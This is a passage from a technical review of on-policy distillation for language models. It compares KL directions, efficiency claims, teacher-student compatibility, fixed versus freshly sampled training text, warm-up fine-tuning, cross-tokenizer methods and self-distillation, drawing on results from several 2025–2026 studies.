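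Some evidence favours using the full vocabulary. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), where a 4-billion-parameter model acts as its own teacher, full-vocabulary training scored 84.1 and 60.0 on two measures, against 82.1 and 57.3 for sampled tokens. But the full-vocabulary version also used a direct gradient of the divergence instead of a policy-gradient update, so the extra probabilities may not account for the whole gain. Memory is becoming less of an obstacle. *OPRD* (2026) calls storing every probability infeasible for long texts, but *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that computes the exact KL by working through the vocabulary in blocks and storing only running totals. A sampled token is good enough to start with, but a team with such a program has little reason to avoid the full vocabulary.

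### What the efficiency figures count

Interest in the method grew after Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teacher-written text and trained one copy with each method, using only math and programming prompts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
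|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. Those hours cover only this last stage and leave out the training of the teacher, a larger model that had also been through reinforcement learning. Leaving that out was reasonable for Qwen, which wanted the large models anyway and used the same two-phase recipe for six smaller ones. A developer who had to train a teacher first would need to count those hours too. The report also gives only the final scores, which don't show whether reinforcement learning had stopped improving.

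The Qwen team concluded that distillation also widened the range of problems its model could solve. The evidence is pass@64, the share of problems with at least one right answer in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left it unchanged at 90.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. But each year's AIME has 30 questions, so each gain is only one more problem solved.

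Thinking Machines set out to reproduce the result with a simpler setup. Its starting point was the 8-billion-parameter model that SFT on 400,000 prompts had brought to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation took it to 70% in about 150 steps, using some 77,000 prompts with four responses to each. The company estimates that this was 9 to 30 times cheaper than reaching 70% by more SFT. It counted floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, and the range comes from different choices about what to include:

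| What the estimate includes | More SFT | On-policy distillation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT data already exists; teacher's grading counted | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 9 times |
| Teacher must also write the SFT data | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 30 times |

A middle figure of 18 times is measured in GPU-hours and reflects how efficiently the teacher's grading can be split across many processors. Leaving out the teacher's computation altogether gives the same figure.

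The company extrapolated both the compute for SFT and its score of 70% from a trend line extended to 2 million prompts, without running SFT at that scale. It didn't run the reinforcement-learning alternative either. It took Qwen's figure of 17,920 GPU-hours and judged, under some assumptions, that this was about as much compute as the extrapolated SFT. The company did run the distillation, and the compute it reported is if anything too high, because it based the calculation on a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used an 8-billion-parameter one that scored slightly better.

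The result also depends on the starting score, and SFT would have compared more favorably from a lower one. On the logarithmic trend of the SFT scores, going from 60% to 70% takes five times as much new data as going from 50% to 60%.

The largest claimed reduction in compute, 50 to 100 times, comes from the experiment in which Thinking Machines distilled a model trained by reinforcement learning back into a fresh copy of its starting point. The copy needed 7 to 10 times fewer steps, and each step took less compute. A reward for a correct answer needs rollouts long enough to reach one, while a teacher can grade short ones, and dense grades are less noisy, so smaller batches are enough. The figure again leaves out the reinforcement learning used to make the teacher. Thinking Machines' interpretation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a strategy, while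 the student only has to learn the one that worked in the end.

The company then repeated this experiment with a single prompt, a calculus limit whose value is 0. The student wrote 256 responses to it at each of 20 steps, 5,120 in all, and came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. Training on one prompt with a reward often teaches the model only to memorise the answer. Here the teacher graded thousands of attempts token by token, and each attempt exposed more of how the teacher reasons. Teacher and student shared a base model, so the student probably lacked only general working habits, which one problem can exercise quite well, though it would hardly be enough to teach a new subject.

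### Does the student have to write the text?

All of these comparisons change several things at once. SFT on teacher text and on-policy distillation differ in who writes the text, how much of the teacher's distribution the student sees, and the direction of the KL. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* varied the writer and the KL direction separately, always using the full vocabulary, and otherwise changed only the learning rate. It trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students against 8-billion-parameter teachers in medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning.

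Averaged over the three tasks, the best result was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The direction of the KL mattered much more than who wrote the text. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every configuration, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Reverse KL did best on text the student was likely to write, and training sometimes collapsed at the higher learning rate.

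The gradients from the opening section explain much of this. The forward gradient on a token never exceeds 1 in size, while the reverse gradient can grow without limit when the student gives substantial probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher.

Student-written text helped in some cases. On a harder version of the arithmetic task, which the students had not trained on, accuracy was 10 to 15% higher with student-written text under both KL directions, although the advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. The three main tasks had short answers, averaging 94 to 135 tokens, which left little room for errors to accumulate. On mathematics solutions averaging 622 tokens, student-written text and reverse KL performed best at the lower learning rate, but each condition was run only once.

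This suggests that part of the advantage over SFT comes from the teacher's probabilities rather than from who wrote the text. It doesn't refute the Qwen or Thinking Machines results, which involved far longer reasoning and larger models. A team with access to the teacher's probabilities should also try them on teacher-written text, which it can generate once and reuse.

### What reverse KL does to variety

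A student trained with reverse KL can get better at producing one good answer while losing the alternatives. In GKD's summarisation experiments, outputs became less diverse as the divergence moved from forward to reverse KL. In reasoning, this loss of diversity matters most at the points where a solution could continue in several ways.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* used entropy to compare how widely a teacher and its student spread probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 1.1 when three tokens are equally likely. On AIME problems, 18.5% of the tokens from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher were at positions with an entropy of at least 1, compared with 6.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter student after on-policy distillation.

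Grading only the sampled token makes it especially hard for the student to recover alternatives it rarely picks. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.49 and the student gives it 0.01, the token's advantage is +3.89. But the student samples it only once in a hundred visits on average, and the other 99 times the grade is for a different token.

The paper also found that the signal is unstable when the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens. In a toy experiment with 80 possible tokens, a student learned from sampled log-ratios. When the teacher's distribution was sharply peaked, the student's most likely token changed about 7 times during training. When the same distribution was flattened, it changed about 84 times, and the student's ten most likely tokens kept changing throughout training.

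The remedy is to add forward KL only where the teacher is unsure:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathcal{L}_t^{\text{reverse}} + \mathbf{1}[H_t > 0.8]\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $H_t$ is the teacher's entropy at position $t$, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Reverse KL applies at every token, and the forward term applies at about 15 to 20% of them. The method computes the forward term over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens to save memory and avoid training the student on the teacher's least likely options.

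The largest gains came with a 4-billion-parameter student. The table averages its results over six mathematics tests, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Training of the 4B student | Average accuracy | At least one of 8 attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on teacher's text, forward KL | 36.6 | 58.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.8 | 56.5 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 41.5 | 56.7 |
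| Entropy-aware distillation | 43.3 | 61.8 |

The standard on-policy method scored almost 5 points higher in average accuracy than distillation on the teacher's text, but its share of problems solved at least once was more than 1 point lower. The entropy-aware version beat the standard method on both measures. Its lead in the share of problems solved at least once was 5.05 points with this student, 2.39 with the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 1.37 with the 0.6-billion-parameter one. The averages are more reliable than the individual test results because the tests are small. The 10-point gain on AIME 2024, for example, amounts to three problems.

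A standard bonus for high entropy, which makes the student less certain, worked less well than the entropy-aware method. It kept the 1.7-billion-parameter student's entropy at a similar level, but average accuracy on the MATH500 test was 66.9%, against 68.7% for the entropy-aware method. The bonus rewards spreading probability over any tokens, including bad ones, while forward KL steers it towards alternatives to which the teacher assigns substantial probability.

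The switch may matter less than having some forward KL. A student trained with the forward term at every position scored 67.6% on the same test and solved 86.2% of its problems at least once, compared with 87.6% with the switch. On AIME 2025, it solved one more problem than with the switch. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* also found that, on student-written text, training with forward KL alone matched reverse KL on single attempts and led to clearly more problems being solved within ten attempts.

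## Why can a stronger teacher fail to improve a student?

Researchers have known since 2019 that a teacher with higher test scores can produce a worse student than a lower-scoring teacher would. Still, choosing the highest-scoring model as the teacher often works.

### The capacity gap

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, trained two-layer image classifiers using teachers with four to ten layers. The larger teachers were more accurate, but as teacher size increased, the students' accuracy rose and then fell. The researchers argued that a larger teacher gives better targets but also becomes too complex for the student to copy. They added that it is more certain, so its soft targets contain less information about the wrong classes. To address this, they distilled the teacher into a medium-sized network and then distilled that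 network into the student. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the student scored 65.2% with no teacher, 66.6% when taught directly by the large teacher and 67.4% with the medium-sized network in between.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this capacity gap in language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the student's cross-entropy loss on new text, which in outline is

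$$L_S = L_T + g(L_T, \tilde{L}_S)\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the student's size, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The factor $g$ grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to match. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, and past some point the increase is larger than the decrease.

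The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers with equal losses should produce equally good students. A student with more parameters or more training data can make use of a better teacher. The gap is therefore in learning capacity, and a difference in size is only one possible cause.

Song and Zheng caution that this law describes pretraining on fixed text, while in on-policy distillation the text changes as the student learns. A larger teacher can also produce a worse student in on-policy distillation. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, a student with half a billion parameters scored 40.8% on mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one, though the largest student improved with every increase in teacher size. *SOD* (2026), a study of small models that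 use tools, found that replacing a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion one lowered a small student's accuracy.

Teachers with similar test scores produced students with different scores. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 77.5% with a small teacher that had finished its reinforcement learning and scored 63.6%. It reached only 73.8% with a larger teacher that had barely started reinforcement learning and scored 66.0%. What a teacher has learned since pretraining seems to matter as well as its score.

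### Compatible reasoning and new knowledge

Li and colleagues found failures that size cannot explain. Their student was DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they tried two teachers on competition mathematics. One was JustRL, the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other was DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly higher than JustRL. The student closed more than 80% of its gap to JustRL but gained nothing from the larger model.

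From this and similar comparisons, they concluded that a teacher can improve a student only if its reasoning is compatible with the student's and it has knowledge that the student's training did not cover.

To test the first condition, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model (one fresh from pretraining) separately with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had roughly equal scores. One teacher was a base model that had gone straight to reinforcement learning, and the other was Alibaba's general-purpose release. The student learned more from the first teacher, whose predictions were closer to its own at the start. The student trained with the second teacher later came just as close to its teacher's predictions, but it never caught up with the other student.

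To test the second, they compared teachers before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model learned little from the 7-billion-parameter one. It learned much more from a version of the same teacher that had undergone further reinforcement learning. It also closed a larger share of the gap to that teacher, so the teacher's better performance can't account for the whole difference. A pair of Qwen teachers gave the same result.

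Li and colleagues reversed the usual direction in one experiment, with JustRL as the student and its own earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, as the teacher. Distillation undid the reinforcement learning almost exactly, as one would expect from copying a weaker model. They then repeated the run with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, which scores higher than JustRL. The student still fell to about the same level, along a nearly identical path.

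This makes sense because the method rewards agreement with the teacher rather than correct answers. The two DeepSeek models had been trained on the same R1 data, and they evidently made similar predictions on JustRL's text. Both therefore gave low grades to the behaviors JustRL had learned through reinforcement learning. The larger model used the same approach more effectively, but the student could not learn that advantage from its grades.

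The second condition, new knowledge, is harder to apply than the first. Li and colleagues inferred it from the teacher's training history and did not measure it separately, so anyone can explain a failed run by saying the teacher had no new knowledge. "Knowledge" may also be too strong a word, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems probably changes how a model reasons more than it adds facts. All of the experiments were in mathematics.

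### What changes when distillation works

Li and colleagues compared the models' predictions using the overlap ratio, which is the share of the student's most likely next tokens that are also among the teacher's most likely. If each list has 16 tokens and 12 appear in both, the overlap is 75%. In successful training with JustRL as the teacher, the ratio rose from 72% to 91%. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, it stagnated from the start.

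The rise in shared tokens is probably more a result of successful training than its cause. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability throughout, so the tokens that newly became shared were unlikely ones. The student learned mostly by shifting probability among tokens that were already likely under both models. Training on the shared tokens alone worked nearly as well as training on the student's whole list, while training only on the unshared tokens worked much less well.

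The unsuccessful teacher's grades were informative. Given one right and one wrong solution by the student, the 7-billion-parameter teacher gave the right one a higher average grade 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL. Yet its grades produced much smaller updates to the student's weights than JustRL's did. Li and colleagues suggest that the grades on different tokens pushed the weights in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they did not test this.

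Even a suitable teacher becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer. Li and colleagues took student solutions of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 0.02 higher. These solutions were unusually long, and many had presumably gone wrong beyond repair, so the decline is probably more gradual in typical text.

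Training showed a similar limit. Responses capped at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens gave the best results. With caps of 10,000 and 15,000, accuracy levelled off or fell, and training became unstable late in the run. With the 15,000-token cap, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of responses and then progressively closer to the beginning.

### Fresh text or a fixed set?

If the student's text can drift away from the kind the teacher grades reliably, it may be better to stop generating new text during training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method called Semi-OPD. The student writes one response to each prompt before training, the teacher grades them all once, and the student trains on this fixed set. The student's token probabilities still change, so the software recalculates each token's advantage at every step.

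The fixed set gave better results than ordinary on-policy distillation in 14 of 17 pairs of models. The models had 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. The table shows six of the pairs, with gains in percentage points averaged over four mathematics competitions.

| Student | Teacher | Initial overlap | Gain from fixed set, whole run | Gain at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 30B Thinking | 58.9% | +7.6 | +9.4 |
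| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 63.4% | +5.9 | +13.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 56.9% | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | 69.4% | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Polaris 7B | 86.8% | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | JustRL 1.5B | 79.7% | −1.4 | +1.4 |

The fixed set was also cheaper. For the 14-billion-parameter student, 100 steps took 63 GPU-hours instead of 480.

The fixed set tended to help more when the initial overlap was lower, with a correlation of −0.73. But the pairs fall into two clusters: the average gain over the whole run was 4.8 points for the nine pairs with an overlap below 64%, and 0.1 for the eight above 69%. Within the lower cluster, the correlation almost disappears (−0.06). The overlap ratio can therefore help in choosing which method to try, but it is a poor predictor of how much a low-overlap pair will gain. All nine low-overlap pairs also come from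 the Qwen3 family, so some other feature of those models may be partly responsible for their larger gains.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a stronger teacher can fail to improve a student because training text has to stay close to both models' writing. The student isn't trained on its own mistakes if the text is too unlike its own writing, and the teacher's grades become unreliable if the text is too unlike the teacher's. Sampling fresh text from the student keeps it close to the student's writing but moves it away from the teacher's.

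Several of their experiments support this. Replacing the fixed student responses with fixed teacher responses made results worse, so a stable dataset was not enough. With fresh sampling, responses in 15 of 16 pairs grew until they were 7% to 113% longer than the fixed ones. Raising the length limit hurt a low-overlap pair but helped a higher-overlap one. In 15 of 16 pairs, the fixed set also had a larger share of tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did. The exception to both 15-of-16 results was the DeepSeek student with JustRL as its teacher, the same pair that succeeded in Li and colleagues' experiments.

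Short text did not fully explain the benefit either. When the researchers kept only the first quarter of each response and used more responses to make up for the lost text, the student learned more slowly and performed worse at the end of training.

### When responses run away

A student's responses can grow so long that it never finishes them. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter student had to find the hundreds digit of 1 + 12 + 123 + … + 123456789. Before training, it gave the right answer, 2, in 5,688 tokens. After 201 steps of on-policy distillation, it worked out the right digit, contradicted itself several times, and reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without giving a final answer. Such responses are full of words like "wait" and "actually", and many are longer than the teacher's.

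A likely reason is that the usual update ignores how a token affects the text that follows. In a muddled solution, "wait" is a sensible next word, so the teacher may score it highly even if the student has already used it fifty times. Using a fixed set of responses from the initial student avoids training on ever longer responses, but those initial responses must be good enough. When the student was a base model, the fixed set did worse than sampling new responses during training.

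### Should SFT on the teacher's text come first?

Li and colleagues found that a warm-up before on-policy distillation helps. They first fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 solutions written by its teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. This student started distillation with a much higher overlap ratio and stayed clearly ahead of one that skipped the warm-up. But it also received far more training in total, so better compatibility may not explain the whole gain.

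Zhao and colleagues found the opposite with two instruction-tuned students, which had already learned to answer questions. A warm-up of one pass of SFT on teacher text raised their overlap by only about half a point. After further training on a fixed set of their own responses, they scored lower than students that had skipped the warm-up. The smaller student scored 30.0% with the warm-up and 39.8% without it, and the larger scored 52.2% with it and 57.4% without it.

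The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because this harm arose with a fixed set. When Zhao and colleagues used fresh sampling on low-overlap pairs, students moved towards the same accuracy whether they had previously trained on teacher text, a fixed set or neither.

The kind of student might explain the rest. A base model writes poor solutions, so good examples should help it, while an instruction-tuned model already has useful habits that SFT could overwrite. The fixed set's failure with a base model fits this explanation. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) fits it more loosely. It trained models to learn the contents of documents and found that a warm-up helped most with the methods that did worst without one.

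But *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* also started from base models, with only brief instruction training, and there a warm-up made the students much worse. With a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, it lowered the scores of students with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 6.6, 15.7 and 19.4 points respectively. One pass of SFT lowered the largest student's starting accuracy by 32 points, and on-policy distillation did not make up the loss. Training a strong student to write like a much weaker model lowers its performance towards that model's level.

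The kind of student is therefore not enough to predict whether a warm-up will help. The teacher's strength isn't enough either, since the warm-up did harm in Zhao and colleagues' study even though the teachers were far better than their students. None of these studies varied only the kind of student while keeping the teacher, text and later training the same. For now, a warm-up is a reasonable choice for a base model with a better teacher, but for an instruction-tuned student, it is better to try training without one first.

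*Simple-OPD* (2026) found that it mattered whether the reasoning in the warm-up text matched that of the teacher used later. Wrong solutions from the teacher worked about as well as right ones, with differences of less than a point at most checkpoints. A student that scored higher after SFT did not reliably score higher after distillation, so a team should judge a warm-up by the student's score after distillation.

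### When the models divide text differently

A teacher and student can also be incompatible because they use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. As *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) explains, comparing two models' probabilities makes sense only if both are choosing from the same vocabulary after the same text. Suppose the student writes "Canberra" as a single token and the teacher writes it as "Can" followed by "berra". The student's one prediction then corresponds to two of the teacher's, so there is no single teacher probability to compare it with.

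Differences between tokenizers affect fewer tokens than one might expect. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied three pairs of models from different families in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*. The paired vocabularies shared only 39% to 65% of their entries, but 86% to 97% of the tokens that students wrote matched a single teacher token. At those positions, shared tokens held about 99% or more of each model's probability.

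Distillation on only the matching positions raised one student's average score on mathematics and code from 27.0% to 32.9%, and another's from 29.6% to 47.4%. When Hou and colleagues also trained the student to give each mismatched stretch of text the same total probability as the teacher did, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points in all 18 settings they tried. The updates from those stretches often had little in common with the updates from the rest of the text, or even opposed them.

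Skipping mismatched stretches of text is a good default, though another way of comparing them might work better. In Hou and colleagues' tests, skipping them scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than *SimCT* (2026), which maps both models' predictions to a common set of units.

### Training the teacher to continue the student's work

All the remedies so far change the student or its text, but Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the teacher in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* They cut off a student's solutions at different points, had the teacher complete them, and rewarded completions that reached the right answer. The teacher could not edit the student's text, so it had to learn to recover from the student's mistakes.

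The table compares this prepared teacher with the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and with a version of that model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on whole problems. It gives average accuracy over eight mathematics tests. The last two columns are for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained by each teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher alone | Teacher continuing student text | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, with handoffs |
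|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80 | 53.66 | 39.96 | 45.33 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.60 | 54.15 | 39.37 | 45.35 |
| Prepared on student text | 60.20 | 56.70 | 41.26 | 47.65 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher 3.8 points better at solving problems alone but only half a point better at continuing the student's work, and it made no real difference to the student. The prepared teacher was worse at solving problems alone than the teacher trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it produced a better student. It also helped a smaller student whose text had not appeared in its training.

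Handoffs had a larger effect than preparation, adding 5 to 6 points with every teacher. In a handoff, the teacher writes a short passage when its most likely next word signals reconsideration, such as "wait", and no such word is among the student's five most likely. The student then continues the response and later trains on all of it, including the teacher's passages.

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning makes a teacher more useful. The results may differ because Li and colleagues' teachers and students came from the same training process, so the teachers had little to teach beyond what they gained from reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues' original teacher scored 35 points higher than the student, so it already had plenty to teach.

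### Checks before training

Most of these problems show up in a few hundred of the untrained student's responses to the planned training prompts. A team should first check how many responses reach an answer within the length limit and how many are right. If few do, a fixed set will probably not work, and the student may need a warm-up.

The next step is to have the teacher grade the responses and calculate the overlap ratio. The open-source training library verl now includes Li and colleagues' version of this measure. Ratios based on lists of different lengths are not comparable. For example, the ratio for the DeepSeek student and JustRL starts at about 72% with lists of 16 tokens and at 79.7% with lists of 64. With lists of 64 tokens, a ratio below about 64% favours a fixed set. The same responses can be used to compare several teachers, since each teacher only has to grade them.

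High overlap between teacher and student doesn't show that the teacher can teach the student anything new. The teacher's training history gives some indication, especially whether it has had reinforcement learning that the student has not. A short trial run is a better test, because overlap and accuracy stopped rising early in Li and colleagues' failed runs.

To set the length limit, the team can cut the responses off at several points and have both models finish them. The teacher's grades are unlikely to help beyond the point where it does no better than the student. If the tokenizers differ, the team can also count how many student tokens match a single teacher token.

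The wording of the prompts is also worth checking. When Li and colleagues switched to the prompt format from the teacher's own training, the share of the gap that the student closed rose from about 80% to 85%. Reusing the problems from the teacher's training also helped, but it made the student's predictions less varied, so they recommend mixing in other problems.

Finally, the accuracy measurements may be wrong. Li and colleagues found that the built-in validation in version 0.7.0 of verl typically understated accuracy by 5 to 7 points, more than many of the gains reported for these methods. Version 0.8.0 fixed the error.

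## What can serve as the teacher when no stronger model exists?

Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to distill, but a teacher doesn't have to be stronger than its student. On-policy distillation only needs a second set of probabilities for the student's text that differs from the student's own in a useful direction. These probabilities can come from the same model with extra text in its prompt, an older copy of it, specialised copies, or even smaller models. Whether the student learns anything new depends on what produced the difference.

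### The same model with extra information

Three papers from 2026 use one model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question $x$. The software then runs the same model over that answer again, with extra information $c$ in the prompt, and compares the two sets of probabilities:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n. The feedback was "Don't include n". Adding that feedback to the prompt changed the model's probabilities mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range, where the mistake was.

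In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a model learning something new this way. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended, and put the relevant material in the teacher's prompt. Before this training, the model answered none of the test questions correctly. It answered 80% fully correctly after SFT on questions and answers about the articles, and 89% after self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 80% after SFT and 98% after self-distillation. A model that could read the right article while answering scored 91% on the test questions and 100% on the indirect ones.

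Self-distillation also helped when the demonstrations contained only short answers. SFT on such answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its reasoning. Self-distillation raised the score to 43.7%, probably because the teacher was the same model and still reasoned at length. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT. Students also sometimes learned to use phrases like "Based on the text..." although their prompts included no such text.

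For self-distillation to work, the model must be able to use what it reads. On a chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion.

### Does a worked solution teach reasoning?

The other two papers applied the idea to reasoning, and their results have held up less well. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* used error messages from failed programs, plus a correct solution if another of the model's own attempts had found one. Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, an error message provides new information even when every attempt fails. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, against 41.2% with reinforcement learning. Partway through training, students scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with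 solutions alone and 48.3% with both.

But the researchers trained and tested on the same programming problems, holding back only half of each problem's test cases. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after 200 steps.

| Model | Self-distillation, training problems with new test cases | Self-distillation, new problems | Reinforcement learning, new problems |
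|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Self-distillation taught the models to solve the problems they trained on, but little of this carried over to other problems. Nor did the gains carry over to other subjects. Self-distillation on one of four sciences raised accuracy in that science about as much as reinforcement learning did, but it lowered average accuracy across the other three sciences and tool use by 7 to 17 points, while reinforcement learning raised that average by about 1 point. In the original paper, self-distillation caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning, but the models there were trained on code and tested on general knowledge, writing and instruction-following.

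*Self-Distilled Reasoner* put a worked solution to each mathematics problem in the teacher's prompt. Its 8-billion-parameter model's score on three competitions rose from 61.8% to 64.8%, compared with 64.0% for reinforcement learning, using the best checkpoint from each method. Self-distillation used one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

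The worked solution seems to have contributed almost nothing. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write long reasoning before answering. In the paper, the teacher used this mode and the student did not. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the mode and the solution separately. The table gives their average scores for the 8-billion-parameter student. Before training, that student scored 63.1 with thinking on and 19.3 with it off.

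| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct problem | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| On | Different problem | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| On | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Off | Correct problem | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Off | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |

With the student's thinking mode on, every version gained about the same small amount. With it off, the student improved only if the teacher's thinking mode was on, and it improved most when no solution was provided. The student had learned to think at length in the mode meant for direct answers. The same weights could already do this in thinking mode, so the improvement required no new information about mathematics.

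Adhinarta and colleagues also found that the first self-distillation update on mathematics pointed slightly away from the direction that would raise reward on new problems. But this measurement is a poor predictor of the result of a whole training run, since some of the same students later gained 25 points with thinking off.

The study did not repeat the experiment with Wikipedia articles, and its criticism may not apply there. A model can use a fact about an earthquake to answer many later questions, but the solution to one competition problem mostly helps with that problem unless the model can work out what is general in it. The evidence so far is that models of this size mostly fail to do this.

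### An earlier checkpoint

An older copy of a model can teach it skills it has lost. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model learned the documents but got worse at following instructions, even when the company mixed in chat examples. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model didn't prevent the loss either.

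The company then ran on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, using general chat prompts and none of the documents.

| Model | Questions about the company | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| Then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The model mostly recovered its ability to follow instructions and kept its new knowledge. Its score on company questions even rose by 5 points. The teacher had less knowledge of the company than the student, so it can't have supplied the answers. More likely, the student became better at using what it had already learned.

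The choice of prompts probably protected the new knowledge, because the original model never graded an answer about the company. In Li and colleagues' experiment, using an earlier checkpoint as the teacher erased nearly everything the student had gained from reinforcement learning, but that teacher graded mathematics, the subject the student had just improved in. A team that wants to restore old skills should therefore keep the new subject out of the distillation prompts.

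The procedure restored only part of the lost general ability when Shenfeld and colleagues tried it on a different model after SFT on new skills. Their self-distillation method prevented most of the loss. Thinking Machines suggests keeping a deployed model up to date by alternating between learning new material and restoring old behaviour, but it tested only one round.

### Specialists merged into one student

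A developer can also make its own teachers by training several copies of one model with reinforcement learning, each in a different subject, and then distilling them all into a single student. For each prompt, the specialist in that subject scores the student's response. Because the specialists and the student start from the same weights, their predictions stay fairly close, which avoids much of the mismatch that makes other teachers fail.

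Xiaomi used this recipe for its MiMo model, and *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the merging as nearly lossless. DeepSeek-V4 applies it at trillion-parameter scale, according to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5 also uses on-policy distillation to transfer and combine abilities (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*). Adhinarta and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Kimi's developers as another example of merging specialists.

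Yang and colleagues measured what merging costs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and two specialists, one in mathematics and one in programming.

| Model | Mathematics, four tests | Programming, three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist in the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
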